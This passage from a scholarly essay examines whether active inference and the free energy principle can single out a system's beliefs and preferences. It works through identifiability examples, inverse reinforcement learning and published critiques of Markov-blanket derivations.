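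The language becomes more informative when a modeller specifies the preferences separately and calculates what the agent will do. Da Costa and colleagues do this for a T-shaped maze. One arm pays $1,000 per step, the other costs $1,000 per step, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. Their active inference agent visits the cue first and then collects $1,000. Their reward-maximizing agent has no reason to favour the cue, because every first move has an expected reward of zero.

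They acknowledge that changing the rewards would make the second agent behave like the first. Deducting $1 for staying in the middle and counting the loss as $1,001 is enough. They object that there is no principled way to choose between $1,001 and $1,005. But the translation evidently works in both directions, so being able to redescribe a rival theory's agents doesn't show that active inference is more fundamental.

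Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, makes a related point on behalf of economics. An ordinary economic agent will also visit the cue if each additional dollar is worth a little less to it than the one before. Kuhn's own example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The path up the first succeeds with probability 0.6 and leads to a height of 1 km, while the second succeeds with probability 0.4 and leads to 1.5 km. Failure means ending up in a chasm at height zero. Both paths give an average height of 0.6 km, and the active inference agent is indifferent between them. Economists can also describe a cautious paraglider who takes the first path and a daring one who takes the second.

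A proponent could reply that the cautious paraglider has a different prior preference. For Kuhn's agent, the logarithm of the preference rises in proportion to height, and a different conversion from heights to preferences would break the tie. That is true, but allowing other conversions changes the claim. Active inference with a fixed conversion implies that a paraglider with these rewards will be indifferent, which may be false. If the conversion can vary, the theory can accommodate all three paragliders, and we can't tell which one we have until we know the preference.

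### When universality empties a description

Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action. In classical mechanics, the action of a path is the difference between kinetic and potential energy, added up over time along the whole path. An object follows a path for which small changes make no difference to the action, to a first approximation. Friston and colleagues define the action of a path as the negative logarithm of its probability, given where it starts, so a system's most likely path has the least action by definition. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* describes the free energy principle itself as stationary action for systems with boundaries.

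The principle of least action applies to every thrown ball, but nobody considers mechanics empty for that reason. To predict a throw, a physicist has to supply the ball's kinetic and potential energies, which depend on its mass and the strength of gravity. The same value for gravity has to work for the next throw and for a pendulum. If physicists could choose a new potential energy for every throw after seeing where the ball landed, the principle would fit any throw but could not be used to predict one.

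The comparison therefore helps the free energy principle only where modellers accept similar constraints. Suppose a researcher estimates a lizard's preference for warmth from its choices among rocks, then uses that estimate to predict what it will do in a new enclosure. The prediction could be wrong, even though the framework assigns every lizard some preference (a later section discusses such tests). The inverting lizard's fear of doom doesn't yield a prediction that could be wrong. After ten steps, a theorist can construct one environment for a lizard that will bask on the eleventh and another for a lizard that will hide, and both fit all the behaviour so far. To choose between them, the theorist would already have to know what the lizard will do.

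*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a doorstop to illustrate another way that beliefs can be empty. An observer first decides which joint states of a system and its environment count as good. The system is a good regulator if there is a set of good joint states that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute to each internal state of the system the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the system senses, if we allow the system to forget some of what it has learned. In this sense, every good regulator has a model of its environment.

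Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off at 23 °C and on at 20 °C. When the heater is on, we can attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room is at 20, 21 or 22 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 21, 22 or 23 °C. These beliefs are crude, but they change with the temperature. A doorstop has only one internal state, so any belief we attribute to it can never change. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs depend on a long exchange with witnesses and clues. The theorem covers both, but the attributed model is useful only for the detective. Most systems that interest biologists fall between the two, and the paper doesn't yet offer a way to measure where.

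In this theorem, the observer chooses the goal and can make it as easy to meet as they like. If every state counts as good, every system is a good regulator, and we can attribute to all of them the belief that anything might be the case. But if the room must stay between 19 and 25 °C, no choice of beliefs will make the thermostat with the broken window a good regulator, because its room stays around 14 °C all night.

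## Can behaviour show which beliefs and preferences a system has?

In the last section, a theorist could invent a whole environment to suit the behaviour. Researchers who fit active inference models to real choices have less freedom. They fix the form of the model, leave a few parameters open, and look for the values that make the observed choices most probable. Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, present this as a way to measure a person's beliefs and preferences, and hope it will help characterize patients. The method works only if the parameters are identifiable, meaning that the available data would single out one set of values for them.

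### Four players who choose alike

Suppose a slot machine has two arms that each pay out a token or nothing, and a player pulls arm A 80% of the time. The odds of the player choosing A are four to one, so the log odds are ln 4, or about 1.39.

In an active inference model, this number depends on how likely the player thinks each arm is to pay, how strongly the player prefers tokens to nothing, and how precise the player's choices are. Suppose the beliefs about the two arms are mirror images, so that if A pays with probability 0.8, B pays with probability 0.2. The arms are then equally uncertain, and the parts of the expected free energy that depend only on uncertainty cancel out. This leaves

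log odds of A = precision × belief difference × log preference ratio

The belief difference is the probability that A pays minus the probability that B pays. The log preference ratio is log(p/q), where p is the prior preference's probability for a token and q is its probability for nothing.

| Player | Precision | Belief difference | Log preference ratio | Log odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 0.6 | ln 10 | 1.38 |
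| Dov | 1 | 0.3 | ln 100 | 1.38 |
| Ema | 0.5 | 0.6 | ln 100 | 1.38 |
| Finn | 1 | −0.6 | −ln 10 | 1.38 |

All four players pull A 79.9% of the time. Dov is less sure than Carla that A is better, but cares more about tokens. Ema has Carla's beliefs and Dov's preference, but chooses more erratically. Finn would rather have nothing than a token, thinks A is the worse arm, and pulls it to avoid winning.

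Many models add a parameter for habit. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) simulates a similar two-armed game and makes the probability of choosing a plan proportional to e^(−γG + E), where γ is precision, G is the plan's expected free energy and E is a bias towards familiar plans. A player who was indifferent to tokens but had a habitual bias of 1.39 towards A would also fit the data.

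### What more data can settle

If the player makes 100 choices and 80 of them are A, the log odds are 1.39 with a standard error of 0.25. After 10,000 choices in the same proportion, the standard error is 0.025. The extra choices give us a more precise estimate of the product of the three factors, but tell us nothing more about the individual factors. Carla and Finn give the same probability to every possible sequence of pulls, so they are exactly non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data from this game can favour one over the other.

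Practical non-identifiability is a lack of information that more data can fix. Suppose we already know a player's beliefs and preferences and want to estimate precision, but the player pulls A 100 times out of 100. Log odds of 5 and 7 both fit well. Over 10,000 pulls, the player should choose B about 67 times if the log odds are 5 and about 9 times if they are 7, so we could easily tell them apart. Noise causes a similar problem. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) simulates an observer with a sensory bias, noisy senses and noisy actions, and finds that all three parameters are easy to recover when actions are fairly reliable but not when action noise is high.

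Modellers remove exact equivalences by assumption. Some of these assumptions are harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every log preference changes no choice, so *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* fixes the average log preference at zero. It also requires precision to be positive, which excludes a player who knows that A pays more, dislikes tokens, and reliably picks the plan with the worse score. This requirement does not exclude Finn, whose precision is positive. To exclude Finn, a model has to take the player's beliefs as known from the task and fit only the rest, as this one does. Its simplest version also sets the log preferences in advance, at 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, and estimates only precision.

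### Preferences or mistakes?

Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer from an agent's behaviour which rewards it is pursuing. They usually assume that they know the environment and that the agent acts optimally, or optimally apart from random errors.

Even when the environment is known, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe two familiar kinds of ambiguity. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes neither which behaviour is best nor what the agent prefers. Other ambiguities matter more, but observers can resolve them by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

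Armstrong and Mindermann add that when an agent may be irrational, its behaviour is ambiguous in a way that varied environments need not resolve. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what a human would do in every situation, any reward function could be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour, because the planner can ignore the rewards and output the behaviour directly.

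Someone who always pulls A might care about nothing and have a planner that pulls A regardless. They might value pulling A for its own sake and choose perfectly. Or they might hate pulling A and have a planner that always picks whatever they hate most.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these contrived explanations. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since a planner and a reward function together generate the behaviour, a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. All three contrived explanations take only a few extra lines once we have the behaviour, so they are about as simple as any explanation could be. A realistic account of a human's values and biases would be longer. There would also be another account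 of about the same length, with the rewards reversed and a planner that reverses them back. These results are semi-formal and depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic account is very short.

They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake or a plausible goal, which behaviour alone cannot supply. Active inference makes a strong assumption of this kind. According to *Active Inference*, when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault lies in its beliefs, its preferences or its model of the world, and never in its decision mechanism, which always optimizes expected free energy. This is true by construction for an artificial agent built that way, but it is a hypothesis about a human or a lizard, and researchers sometimes have to decide when it applies. *Revealing human sensitivity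 to a latent temporal structure of changes* estimated people's priors by assuming ideal Bayesian inference, and cited the complete class theorem in support. It left out the first 400 of each person's 1,000 responses because participants might still have been getting used to the task and using other strategies.

Assuming a perfect planner doesn't rule out the reversed twin, because the beliefs can be reversed instead. Suppose a version of Finn dislikes tokens and plans flawlessly, but misreads all evidence about tokens, so that he expects no token when a plan leads to one and expects a token when it doesn't. He will behave like someone who likes tokens and has accurate beliefs in every game we offer him.

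### Ways to narrow the field

The ordinary Finn is much easier to detect. Suppose the experimenter offers all four players two choices. The first is between a guaranteed token and no token, so the belief difference is 1 for everyone. The second is between a cue that settles an evenly balanced question and a cue that settles nothing, where neither cue affects the chance of a token. The useful cue has an information gain of ln 2, and the preference for tokens plays no part in the second choice, so the log odds of looking at the useful cue are precision × ln 2.

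| Player | Pulls A rather than B | Takes the certain token | Looks at the useful cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80% | 91% | 67% |
| Dov | 80% | 99% | 67% |
| Ema | 80% | 91% | 59% |
| Finn | 80% | 9% | 67% |

The certain token distinguishes every pair of players except Carla and Ema, and a few hundred choices between the cues would usually distinguish those two. The players were exactly equivalent only on data from the original game. The new tests assume that the players understand the offers, an assumption that Finn, who is systematically mistaken, violates.

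Researchers have used both strategies. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, the same people did one task about gains and another about losses. One model gave each person a single prior for both tasks, and another gave each person a separate prior for each task. The single-prior model did better in both blocks of the experiment. The probability that it was the more common pattern among participants was 0.995 in one block and nearly 1 in the other. The result could have been different, because people could have approached the two tasks with unrelated expectations. Each task had its own parameter for randomness, so the result concerns only the prior, not every aspect of how people chose.

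In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) tested whether people track priors and costs separately. They used metamers, which are different pairs of a prior and a cost function that call for the same optimal behaviour. When the experimenter switches pairs, someone who has learned what to do by trial and error has no reason to change, but someone who tracks the prior and the costs separately has to learn the new ones, and their behaviour may shift in the meantime. The results supported separate tracking when people judged time intervals, but not when they adapted their movements to a rotated visual display. The same kind of Bayesian model can therefore fit two tasks while describing what people compute in only one of them.

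*Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* used eye movements to study information-seeking. The researchers fitted each person's precision, preferences and bias towards uninformative habits to the sequence of places they looked at. Where people look before committing themselves is useful evidence because, as with the cues, it depends partly on what they don't yet know.

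We could also ask the players which arm they think is better. Finn would say B, and Dov would report more doubt than Carla. This works only if their answers reflect the beliefs that guide their choices. *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it suggests that people may leave out what they knew beforehand when they report confidence in what they saw.

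Brain recordings might provide independent evidence about one of the factors. Schwartenbeck and Friston mention suggestions that dopamine encodes precision, and researchers can use the quantities fitted with their method to predict brain images. If a dopamine signal were half as strong in Ema as in Carla, that would be evidence that they differ in precision rather than preference. But researchers would first have to show that the signal tracks precision and not, for example, expected reward, and they can't show that from behaviour alone, for the reasons already given.

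### Recovering known parameters

Before fitting a model to real people's choices, researchers often test it on simulated ones. They set parameter values, simulate choices, fit the model to those choices and check whether they get the original values back.

Schwartenbeck and Friston simulated a maze in which the subject could try an arm straight away or first visit a cue that showed where the reward was. Each experiment had 128 trials. They simulated two groups of eight subjects whose average precision parameter differed by a quarter, and recovered the difference accurately. Precision and preference are easier to separate in this maze than on the slot machine, because subjects can seek information as well as rewards. They still describe inferring hidden causes from choices as "usually ill posed". They warn that two parameters may affect behaviour in similar ways, and advise checking whether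 the errors in their estimates are correlated.

Fitting a model to behaviour can recover one parameter well and another hardly at all. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, which does not use active inference, simulated 1,000 agents with three parameters that scale how they value options. The correlations between true and recovered values were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04. A researcher who checked only how well the model predicted choices might not notice that the third estimate was almost unrelated to the true value.

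The model itself can also be hard to recover from behaviour. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) simulated datasets from several models of a decision task, with 23 simulated participants to match the real experiment, and fitted every model to each dataset. The fullest active inference model often scored worse than simpler versions of itself, even on data it had generated. The simpler versions contain some of its learning rules, so they can produce similar behaviour with fewer parameters.

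None of these tests can detect a wrong assumption made in both the simulation and the fitting. Suppose a researcher fixes precision at 1 and the belief difference at 0.6, then simulates thousands of players who meet both conditions. With enough choices per player, she will recover their preferences almost perfectly. But if she applies the same method to Dov, she will estimate his preference at ten to one when it is a hundred to one. If she applies it to Finn, she will wrongly conclude that he likes tokens.

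### Preferences that a model cannot accommodate

A model's structure can also rule out some preferences. Champion, Bowman and colleagues study agents with preferences over both observations and the hidden states that cause them in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. The two sets have to agree, because the likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each state, determines how often each observation would occur if the agent got the states it wanted.

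In their example, there are two states and two observations. The first observation has a probability of 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other. Suppose the agent would prefer to see it 80% of the time. If x is the preferred probability of the first state, then

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

which gives x = 2, and −1 for the other state. These are not probabilities. However the agent divides its time between the states, it will see the first observation between 40% and 60% of the time, so only preferences in that range are coherent.

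This rule would be surprisingly strict for the slot machine. If the only hidden states are being at A and being at B, and the arms pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the strongest coherent preference for tokens is four to one, so Carla's ten to one is too strong. With preferences limited to four to one, we would need a precision of at least 1.67 to explain why she pulls A 80% of the time.

But the limit depends on which states the modeller includes. If we add states for holding a token and holding nothing, and the player can always tell them apart, any preference over those observations becomes coherent again. Champion and colleagues also restrict their claim to models that need both kinds of preference at once. Standard programs that use only one kind work well, and Carla's preference was only about observations. The rule is therefore a check on a model's consistency, and we can use it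 to learn about Carla only if we have other reasons to think that model describes her.

### Exchanging beliefs for preferences

The four players have the same choice rate in one game. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) describe a more general equivalence, which they call object duality, in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*. Only the products of probabilities and utilities affect the choice, as with Anna and Bela, the two lizards that basked for different reasons. We can therefore move some of the utility into the probabilities without changing which plan is best.

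A Jeffrey–Bolker rotation is one way to change a system's probabilities and utilities without changing how it ranks plans. It multiplies each outcome's probability by 1 + βu, where u is the outcome's utility and β is a constant that keeps 1 + βu positive for every outcome, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It then divides each utility by 1 + βu. A plan's expected value changes from V to V/(1 + βV), which rises whenever V does.

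Suppose a player values getting a token at 1 and getting nothing at 0, and thinks that arm A gives a token with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2. With β = 1, the rotation produces an optimist who thinks these probabilities are 0.89 and 0.33 but values a token at only ½. The expected values of the arms change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.44 and 0.17. Both players rank A above B, and they would also agree on the ranking of any other plans. If both always choose the plan they rank highest, their choices between plans will never distinguish them.

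Imperfect choosers reveal more about their beliefs and preferences, because their error rates depend on how far apart the options are. The rotation cuts the gap between A and B from 0.6 to 0.28, a little under half, and the gap between a certain token and A from 0.2 to 0.06, less than a third. No single change in precision can offset both reductions, so an observer who knew the rule that turns gaps into choice rates could tell the optimist from the realist, though that rule is another assumption about the planner.

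Some versions of active inference make agents optimists by design, so we can't exclude the optimist just by arguing that people who have played the machine for long enough will know its real odds. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) compares two ways of including preferences. In the usual one, preferences affect only which plans the agent expects to follow. In the other, they are beliefs about future outcomes, and they shift what the agent expects to happen towards what it prefers. The equation for choosing a plan has the same form in both, although the quantities that go into it differ.

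Rosas and colleagues also show that when active inference converts returns into a prior preference, the preference determines the returns only up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor. A change in scale can be offset by a change in precision, as with Carla and Ema.

### What a fitted preference is evidence for

When a researcher reports that a player prefers tokens ten to one, the data support only the conditional claim that, if the player's precision is 1 and the player's beliefs match the machine's real odds, the preference is about ten to one. Confidence in that number should depend on the evidence for those conditions. A good fit to the choices isn't evidence for them, because Finn's parameters fit equally well.

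Comparing people requires less evidence than identifying their beliefs and preferences. *Slower Learning Rates from Negative Outcomes in Substance Use Disorder* compared ten versions of a model, then fitted learning and choice parameters to each participant in a gambling-style task. If two groups do the same task and their fitted values reliably differ, then something about the groups differs, even if the model's label for it is wrong. A fitted preference is stronger evidence if it also predicts choices in a new task, as the shared prior did across gains and losses.

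An instrumentalist might see all this as support for the view that fitted preferences are only tools. For the ordinary four players, I think it clearly isn't—

a bathroom scale has the same limitation. Its reading depends on mass multiplied by gravity, so on an unfamiliar planet one reading can't tell us either. Nobody concludes that mass is a convenient fiction, because a different instrument, such as a balance, can separate the two. The certain token and the useful cue do the same for Carla, Dov, Ema and Finn.

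The systematically mistaken Finn is a harder case, because no behaviour can reveal his mistake. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such cases with pairs of physical theories that make identical predictions. The relative probability of two such theories never changes, and either will do for prediction. But the difference would matter to anyone who wanted to help Finn, because giving him tokens would make things worse according to his own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann worry about AI systems that infer what people want from what they do and then act on it, so the difference between Carla and Finn is central to their concern.

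Whether there is a fact about which of the two someone is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to behave in certain ways, then Carla and the mistaken Finn are one player under two descriptions, much as 20 °C and 68 °F are one temperature, and the instrumentalist is right that we may use whichever is more convenient. (A later section considers whether the shorter description has a better claim.) If a preference is also an internal state, then the two players differ inside, because Finn has a process that turns good evidence about tokens into false beliefs and Carla does not. This process may be hard to find, and finding it would take assumptions about which brain states count as beliefs, but behaviour is not the only possible evidence. The fact that behaviour fits both descriptions is therefore a reason to be cautious about any particular fitted preference,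 but it supports instrumentalism only if we also assume that there is nothing more to a preference than behaviour.

That premise is more plausible for some systems than for others. We could say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 °C and believes that heaters warm rooms, or that it wants the room as far from 20 °C as possible and believes that heaters cool rooms. A person has memories, speech and many separate choices that could count against the second kind of story. A thermostat has only a switch and a set-point, and perhaps nothing in it makes one story truer than the other.

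## Does a Markov blanket give a system one privileged set of beliefs and preferences?

The thermostat in the last section could be given two opposite sets of beliefs and preferences, and its behaviour favoured neither. The physical argument for the free energy principle might settle such cases, because it doesn't rely on behaviour alone. It derives a system's preferences from its steady-state density, and its beliefs from how its internal states vary with the states of its actual environment. A theorist who follows it therefore can't invent an environment like doom to suit the system.

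*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) presents the argument as a theory of every "thing" that one can tell apart from other things. Critics soon found gaps in the argument, and its defenders have since changed several steps.

### A particle on a spring

The argument starts with a system whose state changes partly by rule and partly at random. Suppose a spring pulls a particle towards a point in a fluid while molecules knock it about. If x is the particle's distance from that point,

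dx = −kx dt + √(2D) dW

where k is the strength of the pull, D is the strength of the random knocks, and dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt.

The particle's position settles into a steady-state density, a bell curve around the centre with variance D/k. The surprisal at x exceeds the surprisal at the centre by kx²/2D. If k is 1 and D is 0.5, the point x = 1 is 1 nat more surprising than the centre, and x = 2 is 4 nats more surprising. On the steady-state reading, these differences are how strongly the particle prefers the centre to each point.

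We can now rewrite the motion in terms of the density. The slope of the log probability at x is −kx/D. Multiplying it by D gives −kx, the spring's pull, so the pull always carries the particle towards more probable positions. In two or more dimensions, the motion can also have a component that circulates along contours of equal probability. For example, if the fluid swirls evenly around the centre, the particle spirals inwards instead of sliding straight in, but its steady-state density stays the same. Two particles with identical preferences can therefore move quite differently.

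Saying that the particle prefers the centre is less informative than saying that it is pulled there. The density depends only on the ratio of k to D, so a particle with k = 10 and D = 5 has the same preferences as ours, although it returns to the centre ten times as fast. Heating the fluid until D is 2 cuts the preference for the centre over x = 1 to 0.25 nats, although the spring hasn't changed. The density is a useful summary of where the particle will spend its time, but anyone who knows the pull and the noise can work that out.

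The preference is not arbitrary, however. If someone claimed that this particle preferred the centre to x = 1 by 3 nats, a long enough record of its positions would show that they were wrong. The objection that any preference fits any behaviour therefore does not apply to the physical argument, though one can still object that it gives a preference to everything with a steady state.

The numbers also depend on how we measure position. If we describe the particle by e^x instead of x, the most probable value of e^x corresponds to x = −0.5, so the "preferred" point moves even though the particle hasn't changed. Proponents have a reason to use x, because the knocks are equally strong everywhere on that scale, as the simplest versions of the derivation assume. But that reason concerns the noise, and it is odd for a particle's preferences to depend on which scale makes the noise uniform.

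### From a blanket to a belief

So far there are no beliefs, because the particle has no internal states. The next step is to sort the states of a system and its surroundings into four groups. For a lizard, the external states might be the weather, the sensory states its skin temperature, the active states the positions of its legs, and the internal states its core temperature. The weather and the core influence each other only through the skin and legs. The skin and legs are then treated as a Markov blanket, which means that someone who knew the skin temperature and leg positions would learn nothing more about the weather from the core temperature.

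Each state of the blanket has a corresponding most probable internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Suppose that when the skin is one degree warmer than usual, the core is on average half a degree warmer and the air two degrees warmer, and that these differences grow in proportion. Multiplying the average core difference by four then gives the average air difference. Proponents interpret this map from inside to outside as belief, so they take a core half a degree above normal to encode the belief that the air is probably about two degrees above normal.

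In their 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues "stipulatively" define the system's belief as the actual distribution of external states given its sensory states, and let the most probable internal state represent that belief. The divergence between the approximate and exact beliefs is then zero, so free energy equals surprisal. Motion towards more probable states is therefore also motion down a gradient of free energy, which they interpret as perception when internal states move and as action when active states move.

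For the lizard in the first section, perception consisted in reducing this divergence, but under the stipulation there is never any divergence to reduce. Friston and colleagues note that in ordinary variational inference only the divergence contributes to the gradients, whereas here it contributes nothing, and they ask whether the talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing".

They answer that the most probable paths of the internal and active states are also those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy readings. They think this goes beyond "as if" arguments. But the steam governor also satisfied the equations of an inference scheme, and that didn't settle whether it was inferring anything.

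### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, compared the version of the derivation that Friston published in 2013 with newer ones. They found that different papers defined the blanket in two ways. Under one definition, the inside and outside do not affect each other directly, while under the other, they are statistically independent in the steady-state density once we know the state of the blanket.

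The absence of direct influence between internal and external variables does not imply that they are conditionally independent given the sensory and active variables, or vice versa. One counterexample has one internal, one external, one sensory and one active variable. Each variable returns towards zero on its own and is also pushed by −⅔ times each of the others that may influence it. The internal and external variables do not directly influence each other, yet at moments when the sensory and active variables have particular values, they still have a correlation of about 0.15. Another system has direct influences between internal and external variables that happen to leave no such correlation.

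For example, if the lizard's skin is warm and its core is cool, the sun has probably only just come out. If both are warm, the sun may have just gone in. The core temperature therefore carries some information about the weather that the current skin temperature does not, even though the weather affects the core only through the skin.

According to the 2013 argument, there is always some belief, fixed by the internal state alone, that makes the system's motion a descent on free energy. Biehl and colleagues also describe systems for which no such belief exists. If we let the belief depend on the blanket as well, the claim becomes true, but only because we can then choose the belief to be the correct distribution.

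Even where a suitable belief exists, it need not be accurate. Suppose the air temperature, given the blanket, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, and the lizard's belief has the same shape but is always three degrees too cold. The divergence between the two curves is 4.5 nats in every state. Because this is constant, it doesn't affect the gradient of free energy, and the lizard moves exactly as it would with an accurate belief. Biehl and colleagues prove that the divergence can be as large as we like.

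In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accepted several of these points. They agreed that neither definition of a blanket implies the other, said that the principle applies only where both hold, and called much of the critique "completely understandable" because early papers hadn't made this explicit. They also agreed that the divergence can be large. They replied that its size doesn't matter as long as it is roughly constant, but conceded that nothing guarantees this.

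This reply defends the equations of motion but doesn't settle what the system believes. If a constant error makes no difference to the motion, a lizard that is right about the air temperature moves just like one that is always three degrees out. Friston, Da Costa and Parr offer two interpretations. We can stipulate that the inference is exact, in which case we can't say what form the beliefs take. Or we can choose a form for the beliefs, such as a bell curve, in which case the system only approximates approximate inference. A modeller who wants to know what the lizard believes has to choose the form, and that choice partly determines the answer.

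### How often do the conditions hold?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the conditions in linear systems with weak couplings, where they could calculate everything. They started with systems in which the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, and asked when the density also has a blanket. To second order in the couplings, and with one variable of each kind, the leftover dependence between inside and outside is proportional to

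(effect of sensory on external × effect of sensory on internal) + (effect of active on external × effect of active on internal)

A lizard's legs move nearby objects and also warm its muscles, so the second product is not zero. The sum is then zero only if the two products happen to cancel. Aguilera and colleagues found some arrangements that avoid the problem, but only when the couplings are weak. One is a one-way loop from the outside through the senses to the inside and back through action.

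The derivation also restricts the circulating part of the motion, and in its simplest form it forbids circulation that couples one of the four groups to another. Aguilera and colleagues found that any influence of one group on another must then be matched by an influence back. Since internal states are not allowed to influence sensory ones, sensory states can't directly influence internal ones either. The four groups then form a chain, external–sensory–active–internal, and the lizard's skin can influence its core only through its legs. Biehl and colleagues had reached the same result and doubted that "sensory" and "active" were still good names.

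Friston and his co-authors do not think the chain is absurd, because it roughly describes a cell, with the membrane as the sensory states and the filaments beneath it as the active ones. They also allow a looser form that permits circulation between external and sensory states and between active and internal ones. Aguilera and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how the looser form leads to free-energy minimization, and that their own calculations raise similar problems for it.

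Heins and Da Costa (2022) responded in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* by working out exactly when missing influences produce a blanket, for systems whose steady-state density is a bell curve. They agreed that missing influences don't always produce one, but argued that whether suitable systems are rare depends on which systems we expect to meet. If each part of a large system interacts only with its neighbours, most of the terms that could spoil the blanket are zero, and the rest are likely to vanish too. A four-variable example may therefore be a poor guide to a much larger system, such as a lizard. They left checking whether realistic models meet the conditions to future work.

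*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on another critique, describes work in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems grow. This work uses "soft" blankets, which may not completely separate a system from its surroundings, and measures how far each one is from an exact blanket. That may be good enough for a modeller, but it doesn't show that a large system will have an exact blanket.

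### Average motion and actual motion

Aguilera and colleagues argue that even if a system meets all these conditions, its free-energy gradient may give little information about what it does. The gradient describes the average motion of a state over all the occasions when the blanket has a given value, but the derivation requires the motion of the most probable state as the blanket changes.

Take an external variable y and a blanket variable b, with equal random noise in each and

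rate of change of y = −y + 2b

rate of change of b = −y − b

The system spirals in towards zero. When b is 1, the average value of y is 0.2, and y is rising at an average rate of 1.8, away from zero. The most probable y, however, is falling at 0.24, because it is always a fifth of b, and b is falling at an average rate of 1.2. Aguilera and colleagues use a spiral of this kind to show that the average flow can point the wrong way. Removing the circulation doesn't help, because the average flow is then roughly zero while the most probable state still moves with the blanket.

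In their reply to Biehl, Friston and colleagues had already said that the interpretation as inference holds only "in expectation", and compared this to how neuroscientists average many brain responses to the same stimulus. Such averages are legitimate, but Aguilera and colleagues object that they can be uninformative about individuals. Even if a population's actions on average maximized the number of genes it passed on, we couldn't predict from this what one animal with its own history would do next.

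### Paths instead of states

Later versions of the argument assign probabilities to whole paths. For the spring, the action of a path (its negative log probability) grows at a rate of (dx/dt + kx)²/4D, apart from a constant. Ignoring that constant, the action does not grow if the particle starts at x = 1 and slides back as it would without noise, but it grows by 0.5 nats if the particle stays at x = 1 for one unit of time.

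This change answers the objection about the two definitions of a blanket. If we know the whole history of the lizard's skin and legs, and how everything started, we can learn nothing more about the weather from its core, because the weather had no other way to affect it. Friston and colleagues show in their 2022 paper that independence between paths follows directly from the missing influences, as long as the sources of noise are independent, without assuming a steady state or restricting circulation. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, calls this "the proper way" to define the boundary of a thing. He adds that a system with a blanket over paths often has one over states too, though this is still a conjecture for large nonlinear systems in general. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), however, holds that steady-state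 densities generally lack the blanket that the paths have.

The path version also allows for memory. If the present state of the skin and legs were an exact blanket, the core could add no information about the present weather, so remembering an hour of sunshine would not help it infer that weather. If the blanket consists of histories instead, the core can retain traces of earlier skin temperatures that the skin has lost, so we should expect a creature that remembers to show the correlation that counted against the older version.

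*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* only partly answers the objection about averages. On its account, sufficiently large systems have so little noise that they always take their most probable path, so their actual behaviour is their typical behaviour. This is plausible for a planet, but for a lizard it depends on whether we can describe its behaviour at a scale where the noise averages out.

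Preferences fare worse. The same paper says that one can interpret the most probable paths as "preferred trajectories", and these are simply the paths that a system follows when nothing random disturbs it. The preferred trajectory of a lizard that has slipped off a cliff leads to the ground. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) warns that the path version describes systems very differently from the state version, and here the difference is large. The particle on the spring could at least be away from the place it preferred, whereas a noiseless system is always on its preferred path. (A later section asks whether a preference that can't fail is a preference at all.)

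### Whose beliefs and whose preferences?

The map from inside to outside exists in many systems. In the linear case, Aguilera and colleagues find that it needs only certain correlations between the states treated as the blanket and the states on either side, and that it can exist even when those states don't form a Markov blanket. Suppose the height of a river varies with the rainfall upstream and with the level of a nearby pond. Each river height corresponds to an average rainfall and an average pond level, so the average pond level maps onto the average rainfall. If this map were enough for belief, the pond would have beliefs about rain, even without a Markov blanket.

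It is also unclear whether the beliefs belong to the internal states. The map connects averages, and the average core temperature is a function of the skin and legs. Suppose the lizard's skin is one degree above normal but its core is 0.7 degrees above normal instead of the usual 0.5. Multiplying 0.7 by four would give air 2.8 degrees warmer than usual, but the theory still assigns a belief of two degrees, because it uses the average core temperature for that skin temperature, not the lizard's actual core temperature. Biehl and colleagues accept that newer versions built on such averages escape their counterexamples, but they question how far the internal states can then be said to encode anything. The path version has the same structure, with histories in place of states. In a system with very little noise, the actual internal path matches the typical one, so the objection is much weaker.

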